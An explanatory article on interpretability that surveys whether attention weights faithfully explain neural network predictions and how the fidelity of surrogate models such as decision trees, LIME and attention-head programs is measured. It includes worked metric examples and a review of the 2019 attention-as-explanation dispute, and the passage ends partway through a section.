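# Faithfulness of attention-based explanations and fidelity metrics for surrogate models

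## What are attention weights, surrogate models and faithful explanations?

Attention is a mechanism that lets a neural network combine information from different positions in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, while giving some positions more weight than others. The weights are numbers attached to words, so people have often displayed them as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) print a film review in which a network put heavy weight on the word "waste", and note that it is tempting to conclude that this word is why the network judged the review negative. Researchers have disputed whether such conclusions are sound ever since.

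A surrogate model is another way to explain a network. It is a simpler or more accessible model that imitates the network, or one part of it, and that people can read in place of the original. People want such a substitute because large networks have billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand. They usually justify trusting a surrogate with a score that measures how closely it agrees with what it imitates.

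### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of attention described here, along with the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. The basic unit of this attention is the attention head, which multiplies each token's vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The head uses the queries and keys for matching, and the value vectors carry the information it will move.

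To compute its result for one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every position it may draw on: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up. It then divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. (Vaswani and colleagues added this because they suspected that large scores would leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from.) Next comes the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights, shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up. For all tokens at once:

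$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here is one row, with invented numbers. The text is "the film dragged", and the head is computing its result for "dragged". Each key has four entries, so √d_k is 2. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the three keys are (1, −1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0).

| Position | Dot product | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
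|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (4, 0) | (0.36, 0) |
| film | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 2) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| dragged | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, −2) | (0, −0.49) |
| Total | | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (1.03, 0.84) |

The weighted sum is (1.03, 0.84). The model multiplies this by another learned matrix to get the head's output, then adds that output to its existing vector for "dragged".

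If the value vector for "film" were (0, 0), the attention weights would stay the same, because they are computed without the value vectors. But the sum would become (0.36, −0.49), and "film" would contribute nothing to it despite receiving two thirds of the attention. The weights determine which positions a head copies from, while the value vectors and the output matrix determine what it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats these as two separable operations and justifies this with a thought experiment, in which a model is run once to record every attention weight and then again with those weights held fixed. In the simplified, attention-only transformers the paper studies, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so what the heads copy can be studied separately from how the weights are computed.

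### One attention layer, or hundreds of heads

The networks in the 2019 dispute were much smaller than a modern language model. Jain and Wallace mostly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer on top gives each hidden state *h_t* a weight *α_t* and passes the weighted sum Σ *α_t h_t* to a final layer, which outputs the prediction. The scoring rule differs a little from the transformer's (a small network can replace the dot product), and when the task has no second text to supply a query, the model learns a fixed query or uses none. Each text gets one list of weights, with one weight per word, and the final layer receives only the sum weighted by that list.

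That arrangement makes it natural to read the weights as importance scores. However, Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the vectors being weighted may already contain information from other words. A large weight at "waste" is strictly a weight on the hidden state at that position, which the BiLSTM built partly from the surrounding words.

A transformer does not produce a single list of attention weights. The part of Vaswani and colleagues' model that reads the input has six layers, with eight heads in each attention layer. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) examines models including GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, Llama-3B, which has 672, and TinyLlama, which has 704. For a text of 100 tokens, the 2019 type of classifier produces 100 weights. In GPT-2 small, each token can attend only to itself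 and earlier tokens, which gives 5,050 weights per head and more than 700,000 in all. Every head adds its output to a running sum that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Later layers read from that sum, so a head in the tenth layer uses vectors that nine layers have already altered. Anyone who wants to shade words by attention in such a model has to pick some heads or average over them, and justify that choice.

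### Three kinds of surrogate

Surrogates differ in how much of a network they imitate, and some imitate all of it. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) describes an early example, a program called TREPAN that builds a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input, to copy a trained network's classifications. TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's classifications. It grows the tree one question at a time, starting where the tree disagrees with the network on the largest share of inputs. If a branch has too few real examples to choose a good question, TREPAN generates artificial ones and uses the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions so that people could still read it.

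They scored the trees by fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. On a heart-disease data set, fidelity was 94.1%, while the tree's diagnosis was correct in 81.8% of cases. Fidelity can be higher than accuracy because it also counts cases where the tree repeats the network's mistakes.

A local linear surrogate approximates a model only near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for building one. To explain how a classifier labels a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original and allows only a handful of words a non-zero coefficient. Those words and their coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's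 medical example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the surrogate lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters for this patient may not matter elsewhere.

LIME can still be useful. The same paper describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

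Hayes and colleagues imitate individual attention heads. They show a language model a summary of where a head's largest weights fall on sample sentences and ask it to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. The language model can revise its program once, after seeing where the predictions were wrong. A finished program might amount to "attend to the first token". The program replaces only the head's attention weights, so when the researchers insert it into the network, they keep the network's own value vectors.

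None of these procedures requires the surrogate to work the way the original does. TREPAN and LIME use only the original model's inputs and outputs. The Python programs have to match a head's attention weights, but a program can do so by parsing grammar or counting positions, without using queries or keys.

### Fidelity, plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a text generator is trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier. Its sentences will sound right, but nothing ties them to what the classifier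 did. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes. If that explanation is unfaithful, it may be worse than no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people should not judge faithfulness. Someone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though they don't reflect how the model reached its predictions.

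Faithfulness cannot be the only aim of an explanation. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues note in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022) that if people didn't need to understand the explanation, the most faithful one would be the network itself. Anything shorter leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to say for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough.

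Fidelity serves as a substitute for faithfulness because it can be measured. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), faithfulness remains "an open validation problem" that researchers approach through proxies. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires the premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this premise, mostly without stating it. They describe the premise but do not defend it.

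Some authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation faithful when its outputs stay within a set error of those of the circuit it describes, which is fidelity in the terms used here.

### Attribution and ablation

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. LIME's coefficients are attributions, and people who shade words by attention weight treat the weights as attributions. Other attributions use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this sensitivity from a word's actual effect on the prediction, which one can estimate with the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector.

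The most direct method is ablation, which means removing or blanking something and seeing what changes. In leave-one-out ablation, a researcher removes one word at a time. If a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and 0.70 once "waste" is removed, then "waste" gets a score of 0.25. Researchers can also ablate a network's components. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes ablating an attention head by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with the head's average output over a data set.

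Ablation is an imperfect measure of importance. A review with a word removed is unlike the texts the classifier trained on, and Bastings and Filippova warn that the prediction may shift because the input is odd rather than because the word was important. The averaging method reduces that problem for heads. Redundancy is harder to deal with. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant unless they are removed together.

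### Three claims an explanation can make

The weakest claim is that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. A decision tree with 94% fidelity supports this claim for inputs like the test examples.

A stronger claim is that the same input features matter to both models. Agreement on outputs does not establish this, because different features often carry the same information. For example, a classifier that looked for "Posting" and one that looked for religious vocabulary could agree on nearly all the newsgroup posts, but disagree once the headers were removed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) treats this as normal: for many real tasks, several models perform almost identically while relying on different features. Agreement on every possible input would establish the stronger claim, at least as measured by ablation,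 because deleting a word only produces another input on which the models agree, but nobody can test every input.

The strongest claim is that the explanation goes through the same internal steps as the network, which even perfect agreement between the two would not establish. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses sorting algorithms as a familiar example. Two of them can return the same list for every input, with every number in the list mattering equally to both, and still compare and move the numbers in quite different ways. Olah is concerned with the sparse networks that researchers train to stand in for a layer of a language model. Such a replacement may match the layer on ordinary text by using a different computation, and then behave differently on unfamiliar kinds of text.

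Other papers divide the scale differently. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) has two grades, behavioural faithfulness for matching outputs and explanatory faithfulness for matching internal steps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has six. It ranks a successful swap, in which a reconstruction replaces part of a network and preserves its behaviour, two grades below mechanistic faithfulness. The top grade requires an account to predict how changes it was not fitted to affect both the network's internals and its behaviour. The paper also warns that a grade does not necessarily imply the one before it. For example, an account could identify the right steps but model them so crudely that its outputs match the network's less closely than a good imitation's would.

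The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues do not fit neatly on any of these scales. A program that matches a head's attention weights matches something inside the network, which a decision tree does not. But the weights are the result of only one step, and matching them does not show how the head's queries and keys produced them or what the head then did with them.

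## How is the fidelity of a surrogate measured?

Researchers can compare the outputs of a surrogate and a network, compare their attention weights, or measure how the network's behaviour changes when they swap the surrogate in. They then need a formula to turn the comparison into a number. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders.

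### Agreement on outputs

The simplest score is label agreement, the percentage of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same label. Craven and Shavlik used it for their decision trees, which scored between 85.7% and 95.9% across four data sets. A surrogate's fidelity can also be lower than its accuracy. On the task with the lowest score, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the tree matched the labels of the network it was copying 85.7% of the time and the true labels 87.6% of the time.

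Label agreement doesn't measure differences in confidence. If a network gives a review a 0.51 probability of being negative and the surrogate gives it 0.99, their labels still agree. Agreement can also be high just because one label is common. When a network predicts "no" for 95% of inputs, a surrogate that always predicts "no" has 95% fidelity.

Ribeiro and colleagues compare probabilities instead. LIME chooses its linear model by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies of the text:

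$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *x* is the original text, *z* is an altered copy, *f* is the classifier's probability, *g* is the surrogate's prediction and *D* is a distance between texts. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy twice as far away gets 0.02. The setting σ determines what counts as "local", and changing it changes both the surrogate and its score.

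A squared error is hard to interpret alone. If the classifier's output barely moves when words go missing, a surrogate that always returns the same number will have a tiny error. R squared deals with this by dividing the error by the variation in the network's own outputs:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x (f(x)-g(x))^2}{\sum_x (f(x)-\bar f)^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always returns the network's average output $\bar f$ scores 0. Scores can also be negative, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) interprets as an explanation doing worse than a constant. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses R squared for DeBERTa, a transformer used here to grade writing. The score is the share of the variation in DeBERTa's grades that a model built on measurable features of the writing can reproduce. The calculation does not use human grades.

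Fidelity is meant to measure how closely a surrogate matches its model, so a high score doesn't show that the surrogate predicts the real data well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured the R squared between regression networks and their surrogates, and found that several surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real data worse than linear models trained directly on it. These surrogates had copied most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made the network better than a simpler model.

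R squared is also an aggregate, so a high value can hide one disastrous error. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which is about surrogates that help choose designs, proves this with an example. Half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate values every candidate correctly except one of the worthless ones, which it values at, say, 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, R squared is 0.995, but anyone who uses the surrogate to pick the best candidate will pick that one.

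When the output is a probability distribution over many options, such as a language model's prediction of the next token, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With *p* as the network's distribution and *q* as the surrogate's, KL is 0 when the two are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite if *q* gives zero probability to an option that has nonzero probability in *p*. KL rises much less when *q* gives probability to options that have none in *p*. For example, if *q* reduces every probability in *p* by 10% and moves the freed probability to such options, KL is only 0.11.

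### Similarity of attention weights

Attention weights are also distributions, one per row of the attention matrix. Let *a* be a row of the network's weights and *b* the surrogate's version of it. The total variation distance is

$$\text{TVD}(a,b)=\frac12\sum_i|a_i-b_i|$$

This is the smallest share of attention that one would have to move to turn one row into the other. It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that have no positions in common. Jain and Wallace used TVD to compare a network's outputs, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to compare attention weights:

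$$\text{JSD}(a,b)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(a\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(b\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(a+b)$$

Comparing each row with the average of the two keeps the result finite even when one row contains a zero, which is useful for surrogates that give most positions no attention. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Hayes and colleagues score their programs by intersection over union (IoU), computed over a whole attention matrix *A* and the program's version *Â*:

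$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

An IoU of 0.79 sounds as though the program gets 79% of the attention right, but the true figure is higher. For any two numbers, the smaller plus the larger equals their sum, and the larger minus the smaller equals their absolute difference. Each row of both matrices sums to 1. So in row *i* the minima and maxima together add up to 2, and they differ by 2*T_i*, where *T_i* is the TVD of that row. The minima must then sum to 1 − *T_i* and the maxima to 1 + *T_i*. Adding up all *n* rows, with *T* as the mean TVD per row, gives

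$$\text{IoU}=\frac{n-nT}{n+nT}=\frac{1-T}{1+T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{1-\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

*Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions* (Moulton and Jiang, 2018) uses this relation for a single pair of distributions. *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (2026) points out that the two measures therefore carry the same information. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives a short proof that the minima sum to 1 minus the TVD, which is the first half of the relation.

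Hayes and colleagues report average IoUs of 0.79 for Llama-3B and 0.69 for GPT-2 small, which correspond to about 12% and 18% of the attention being misplaced. These IoUs are averages over many heads, so the converted figures are lower bounds on the average share of misplaced attention. For example, two heads with IoUs of 1.00 and 0.58 average 0.79, but they misplace 0% and 27% of their attention, which averages 13%, above the converted 12%.

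IoU and TVD do not depend on where the misplaced attention goes, and Moulton and Jiang criticise IoU for this. Suppose the network's row is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and the surrogate's is (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.2), so the surrogate has moved a fifth of the attention to a position that the head never used. Now suppose the rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), so both use the same two positions in different proportions. IoU is 0.67 in both cases, but JSD is 0.14 in the first and 0.02 in the second. JSD is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to know which positions a head uses. However, all three metrics penalise attention that is misplaced by one token as much as attention that is misplaced by fifty.

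Rank correlation compares the order of the weights and ignores their size. Kendall's τ takes every pair of positions, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Jain and Wallace could use it to compare attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out ablation results because it needs no common scale. They acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise. A pair of words with almost no attention counts as much as a pair that includes the most attended word, and the film reviews in one of their data sets average 179 tokens, which makes 15,931 pairs.

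The following example compares two surrogates with one true row. Surrogate A gets the two largest weights exactly right but swaps the two smallest. Surrogate B ranks every position correctly but puts far too much weight on the first.

| | Weights | IoU | TVD | JSD | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True row | (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) | | | | |
| Surrogate A | (0.60, 0.25, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.905 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.67 |
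| Surrogate B | (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.064 | 1 |

For A, the minima sum to 0.95 and the maxima to 1.05, so its IoU is 0.905. One of A's six pairs is in the wrong order, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6. For B, the minima sum to 0.70 and the maxima to 1.30, and no pair is in the wrong order. A is therefore much better than B by IoU but worse by τ, on which B's score is perfect.

Both rankings are valid for different uses. B is better for only listing the words from most to least attended, but A is better for predicting the head's output, because the output is a weighted sum and B misplaces 30% of the weight. None of the four scores uses the value vectors, though, so misplacing 5% of the attention counts the same whether the value vector at that position is large or zero.

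### Scores from a replacement test

In a replacement test, researchers run the network with the surrogate in place of one of its parts and measure how the network's behaviour changes. For language models a common measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a swap raises perplexity to 23, that is a 15% increase. Hayes and colleagues report the percentage increase because raw perplexities differ between models and texts.

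Perplexity depends only on the probability given to the correct token. Suppose a network gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and after the surrogate is swapped in, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Perplexity is unchanged, although 30% of the probability has moved from one wrong token to the other. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions does reflect the change, with a value of 0.42 nats.

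Task accuracy is coarser still. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) studies compressed language models, which, like surrogates, are meant to behave like the originals. It classes accuracy and perplexity as capability metrics, and KL and "flips" as distance metrics. A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a network answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, and a swap turns 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 60% even though a fifth of the answers have flipped. Accuracy is also noisy on small tests. Hayes and colleagues use 200 questions per benchmark, and at that size an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

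Flips are easy to understand. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the flip rate was roughly equal to the TVD between the two models' outputs. Its relation to KL followed a power law, so doubling the KL need not double the number of changed answers.

A replacement score can also contradict a score for the part itself. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared two substitutes for a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. One was a transcoder, a wide network with few active units, trained to predict a layer's output from its input. The other was the original layer with all but its most active neurons switched off. They scored each substitute by the share of variance in the layer's output that it failed to reproduce (1 minus R squared), and by the KL divergence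 between the whole model's predictions before and after the swap.

At first the pruned layer did badly on both KL and reconstruction. In Gemma 3 4B, its unexplained share of the variance was above 1, so its R squared was negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct its output. With this correction, the pruned layer did better than the transcoders on KL but still clearly worse on reconstruction, and the pattern held in other models. They conclude that part of what transcoders reproduce is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but they trained the linear map partly on KL, which may have improved the pruned layer's KL score.

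### Baselines, held-out data and the choice of inputs

Surrogate B has an IoU of 0.54 with the true row. Uniform weights of 0.25 have an IoU of 0.48 with the same row, and a row with all its weight on the first position gets 0.43. B has learned the right order of the positions, but its weights are only slightly closer to the true ones than uniform weights, which use no information about the head.

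For many heads of large language models, a surrogate needs to beat a baseline that always picks the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models tend to attend heavily to the first token, which makes it an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token gets far more weight than any other, while its value vector is unusually small. If a head gives the first token 90% of its attention in every row, a one-line program that always returns that token misplaces 10% of the attention and has an IoU of 0.82. Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with uniform attention, a random token in each row and a random column for the whole matrix, but not with a first-token baseline. Their averages therefore do not show how much of the agreement comes from sinks.

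Short texts inflate fidelity scores more than long ones do. In a model that attends only to the current and earlier tokens, the first row of every attention matrix is a single 1, so any valid program matches it. In a ten-token sentence, this row makes up a tenth of the matrix.

A replacement test needs a baseline too. Hayes and colleagues set the same heads' contributions to zero and, in a separate comparison, insert programs written for a different type of head. If deleting a head raises perplexity no more than replacing it with a program does, a small rise after replacement is evidence that the head was dispensable, but only weak evidence that the program reproduces what the head does.

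Measuring fidelity on held-out data guards against memorisation. A program that stored the attention matrices from its example sentences would have an IoU of 1 on those sentences but be useless on any others. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure IoU on held-out sentences. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* fits one of its surrogates to 80% of the data and computes R squared on the other 20%. Ribeiro and colleagues instead suggest estimating LIME's faithfulness on the same altered copies that LIME was fitted to, which will tend to overestimate it.

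Even held-out data usually comes from the same source as the data used for fitting. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the source of the inputs part of the definition:

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big]$$

The error is an average over inputs *X* drawn from a distribution μ, which can differ from the distribution of the fitting data. The error has no definite meaning unless μ is specified. In LIME, μ is a distribution over texts with random words missing, so a good score is evidence of fidelity on fragments that nobody would normally write. Hayes and colleagues measure IoU on TinyStories, a collection of stories they chose because simple text makes it easier to isolate what a head does. Their scores may not hold for contracts or computer code.

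### Requirements for a surrogate-based measure

Some explanations do not come with a surrogate. A list of important concepts, for instance, predicts nothing by itself, so researchers have to add a rule that turns the list into an output before they can score it. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examine how researchers do this for image classifiers. The explanations they study consist of concepts and a number for each concept's importance to each class. A concept here is a direction in the network's internal representation that may correspond to something like a car tyre.

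Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a reader must do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation requires another neural network, the explanation explains little. The surrogate should also use every component of the explanation, since an error in an unused component cannot affect the score. Finally, the metric should cover all outputs, not only the predicted class.

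They found that two earlier measures, from methods called ICE and ConceptSHAP, met none of the three. To show that this matters, they started with a perfect explanation, copied from the weights of the classifier's final layer, then randomised the importance numbers, and finally randomised the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. ICE's measure still gave a perfect score after the first step, because its surrogate never uses the importance numbers. One version of ConceptSHAP's measure, which trains a small network as part of the surrogate, gave a better score instead, rising from 9% agreement with the classifier's top choice for the perfect explanation to 98% for the fully random one.

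Kumar and Ahuja's own surrogate needs no training. It multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its importance to a class and adds up the products. They score it on the probabilities of all classes, using what amounts to the mean TVD, and also on the raw class scores before the softmax, because softmax can hide errors in unlikely classes. Both errors grew at each step of the test. With random importance numbers, top-choice agreement, which they computed for comparison, fell only from 100% to 97.5%, while the mean TVD rose from 0 to 0.86. The surrogate still picked the classifier's top class nearly every time, but on average 86% of its probability would have had to move to other classes to match the classifier's.

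## What did the 2019 dispute over attention as explanation establish?

Jain and Wallace knew of no earlier formal test of whether the words that receive the most attention are responsible for a network's output. Their tests, and most of the replies over the next three years, used the small recurrent classifiers described earlier.

The experiments gave good evidence that a BiLSTM's attention weights do not reliably show which words its prediction depends on. They did not establish the better-known claim that attention cannot be a faithful explanation because other weights would have led to the same prediction.

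### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to have two properties. The weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction, because otherwise the different weights would be an equally plausible explanation.

They tested both properties on seven classification data sets, and also on question answering and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The classification data were sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDb), tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), world or business news (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for detecting diabetes and the other for telling chronic from acute anaemia. Texts averaged 19 tokens in SST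 and 2,188 in the anaemia data.

Jain and Wallace ranked words by importance using gradients and leave-one-out ablation, and compared each ranking with the attention ranking by Kendall's τ. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so a gradient measures how the prediction responds to a small change in a word when its share of attention stays the same. For contrast, they also trained an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so no information passes between words before attention combines them. The table gives mean values of τ, with a range where the two classes differ.

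| Data set | BiLSTM attention and gradients | Averaging encoder's attention and gradients | BiLSTM attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

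A τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the BiLSTM on 20 Newsgroups, the figure is only about 55%. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM did worse because its hidden states mix information from different words.

Jain and Wallace gave two replies to the concern that noise from unimportant words lowers τ. First, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention, by more than 0.2 on average, although noise should have affected them too. Second, the averaging encoder's attention correlated with leave-one-out scores better than the BiLSTM's did, by about 0.375. They conceded that attention might still agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores on the few most important words, that neither of these measures is a ground truth, and that nobody can say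 how high τ should be.

Even Jain and Wallace's main critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), found the correlation experiments convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The objection to those experiments came from a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues. According to Bibal and colleagues, that study found that LIME and four other explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another, which led Neely and colleagues to reject agreement between methods as a criterion. This weakens any conclusion from a single low τ. It weakens the contrast between the two encoders less, because Jain and Wallace used the same measures and texts for both, and τ was far higher for the encoder in which words could not exchange information.

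### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace ran a trained BiLSTM on a text, kept its hidden states fixed, and shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times. They recorded the median change in the prediction, measured by TVD. For the negative film review with heavy attention on "waste", the median change was 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, even though one word had received most of the attention.

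They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly unchanged. For each text, an optimiser maximised the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights while keeping the TVD between predictions within 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. In the film review, this moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Across the data sets, the search often found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69.

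The diabetes data were an exception. When a summary indicated diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that are nearly certain signs of the disease.

A small median change per text can hide larger effects on a whole data set. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the shuffling and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Shuffling lowered F1 by 0.04 on AG News, by 0.13 on IMDb and by 0.22 on the anaemia data. On the diabetes data, every change they made to the weights reduced F1 to 0. The claim that attention weights have no effect on these classifiers' predictions is therefore an exaggeration.

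### Why different weights can give the same prediction

Tutek and Šnajder also explain why shuffling often does so little. The final layer multiplies the weighted sum of hidden states by a vector θ and adds a constant *b*. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the result equals a weighted average of separate scores, one per position:

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t+b=\sum_t\alpha_t s_t,\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t+b$$

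The score *s_t* is the output the classifier would give if all the attention were on position *t*. The sigmoid then turns the average into a probability.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier outputs the probability that a review ending in "what a waste" is positive. The original attention weights on those three words are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and the changed weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

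| Encoder | Scores for "what", "a", "waste" | Probability with original weights | Probability with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word processed alone | 0, 0, −5 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| BiLSTM | −4.4, −4.6, −4.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the BiLSTM, information from "waste" has spread to the other two hidden states, so it hardly matters which of the three gets the attention. Tutek and Šnajder found this pattern in real classifiers. On AG News, an average hidden state alone would give the correct class a probability of 0.89. On the anaemia data, where shuffling did far more harm, that probability was 0.57.

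The formula also shows why adversarial weights are easy to find. An average IMDb review has 179 weights. New weights preserve the prediction exactly if they sum to 1 and give the same average score. These two equations leave 177 dimensions of freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point less formally. They argued that a binary classifier reduces all these weights to one number, so many combinations should be expected to produce that number. The existence of alternative weights is therefore weak evidence about how a classifier works. The degree to which they can differ from the originals is more informative, because very different weights must put most of the attention on other words whose scores average to the same result.

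### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Their first objection was that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states and is trained together with all the other layers. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from this layer and found new ones separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce them.

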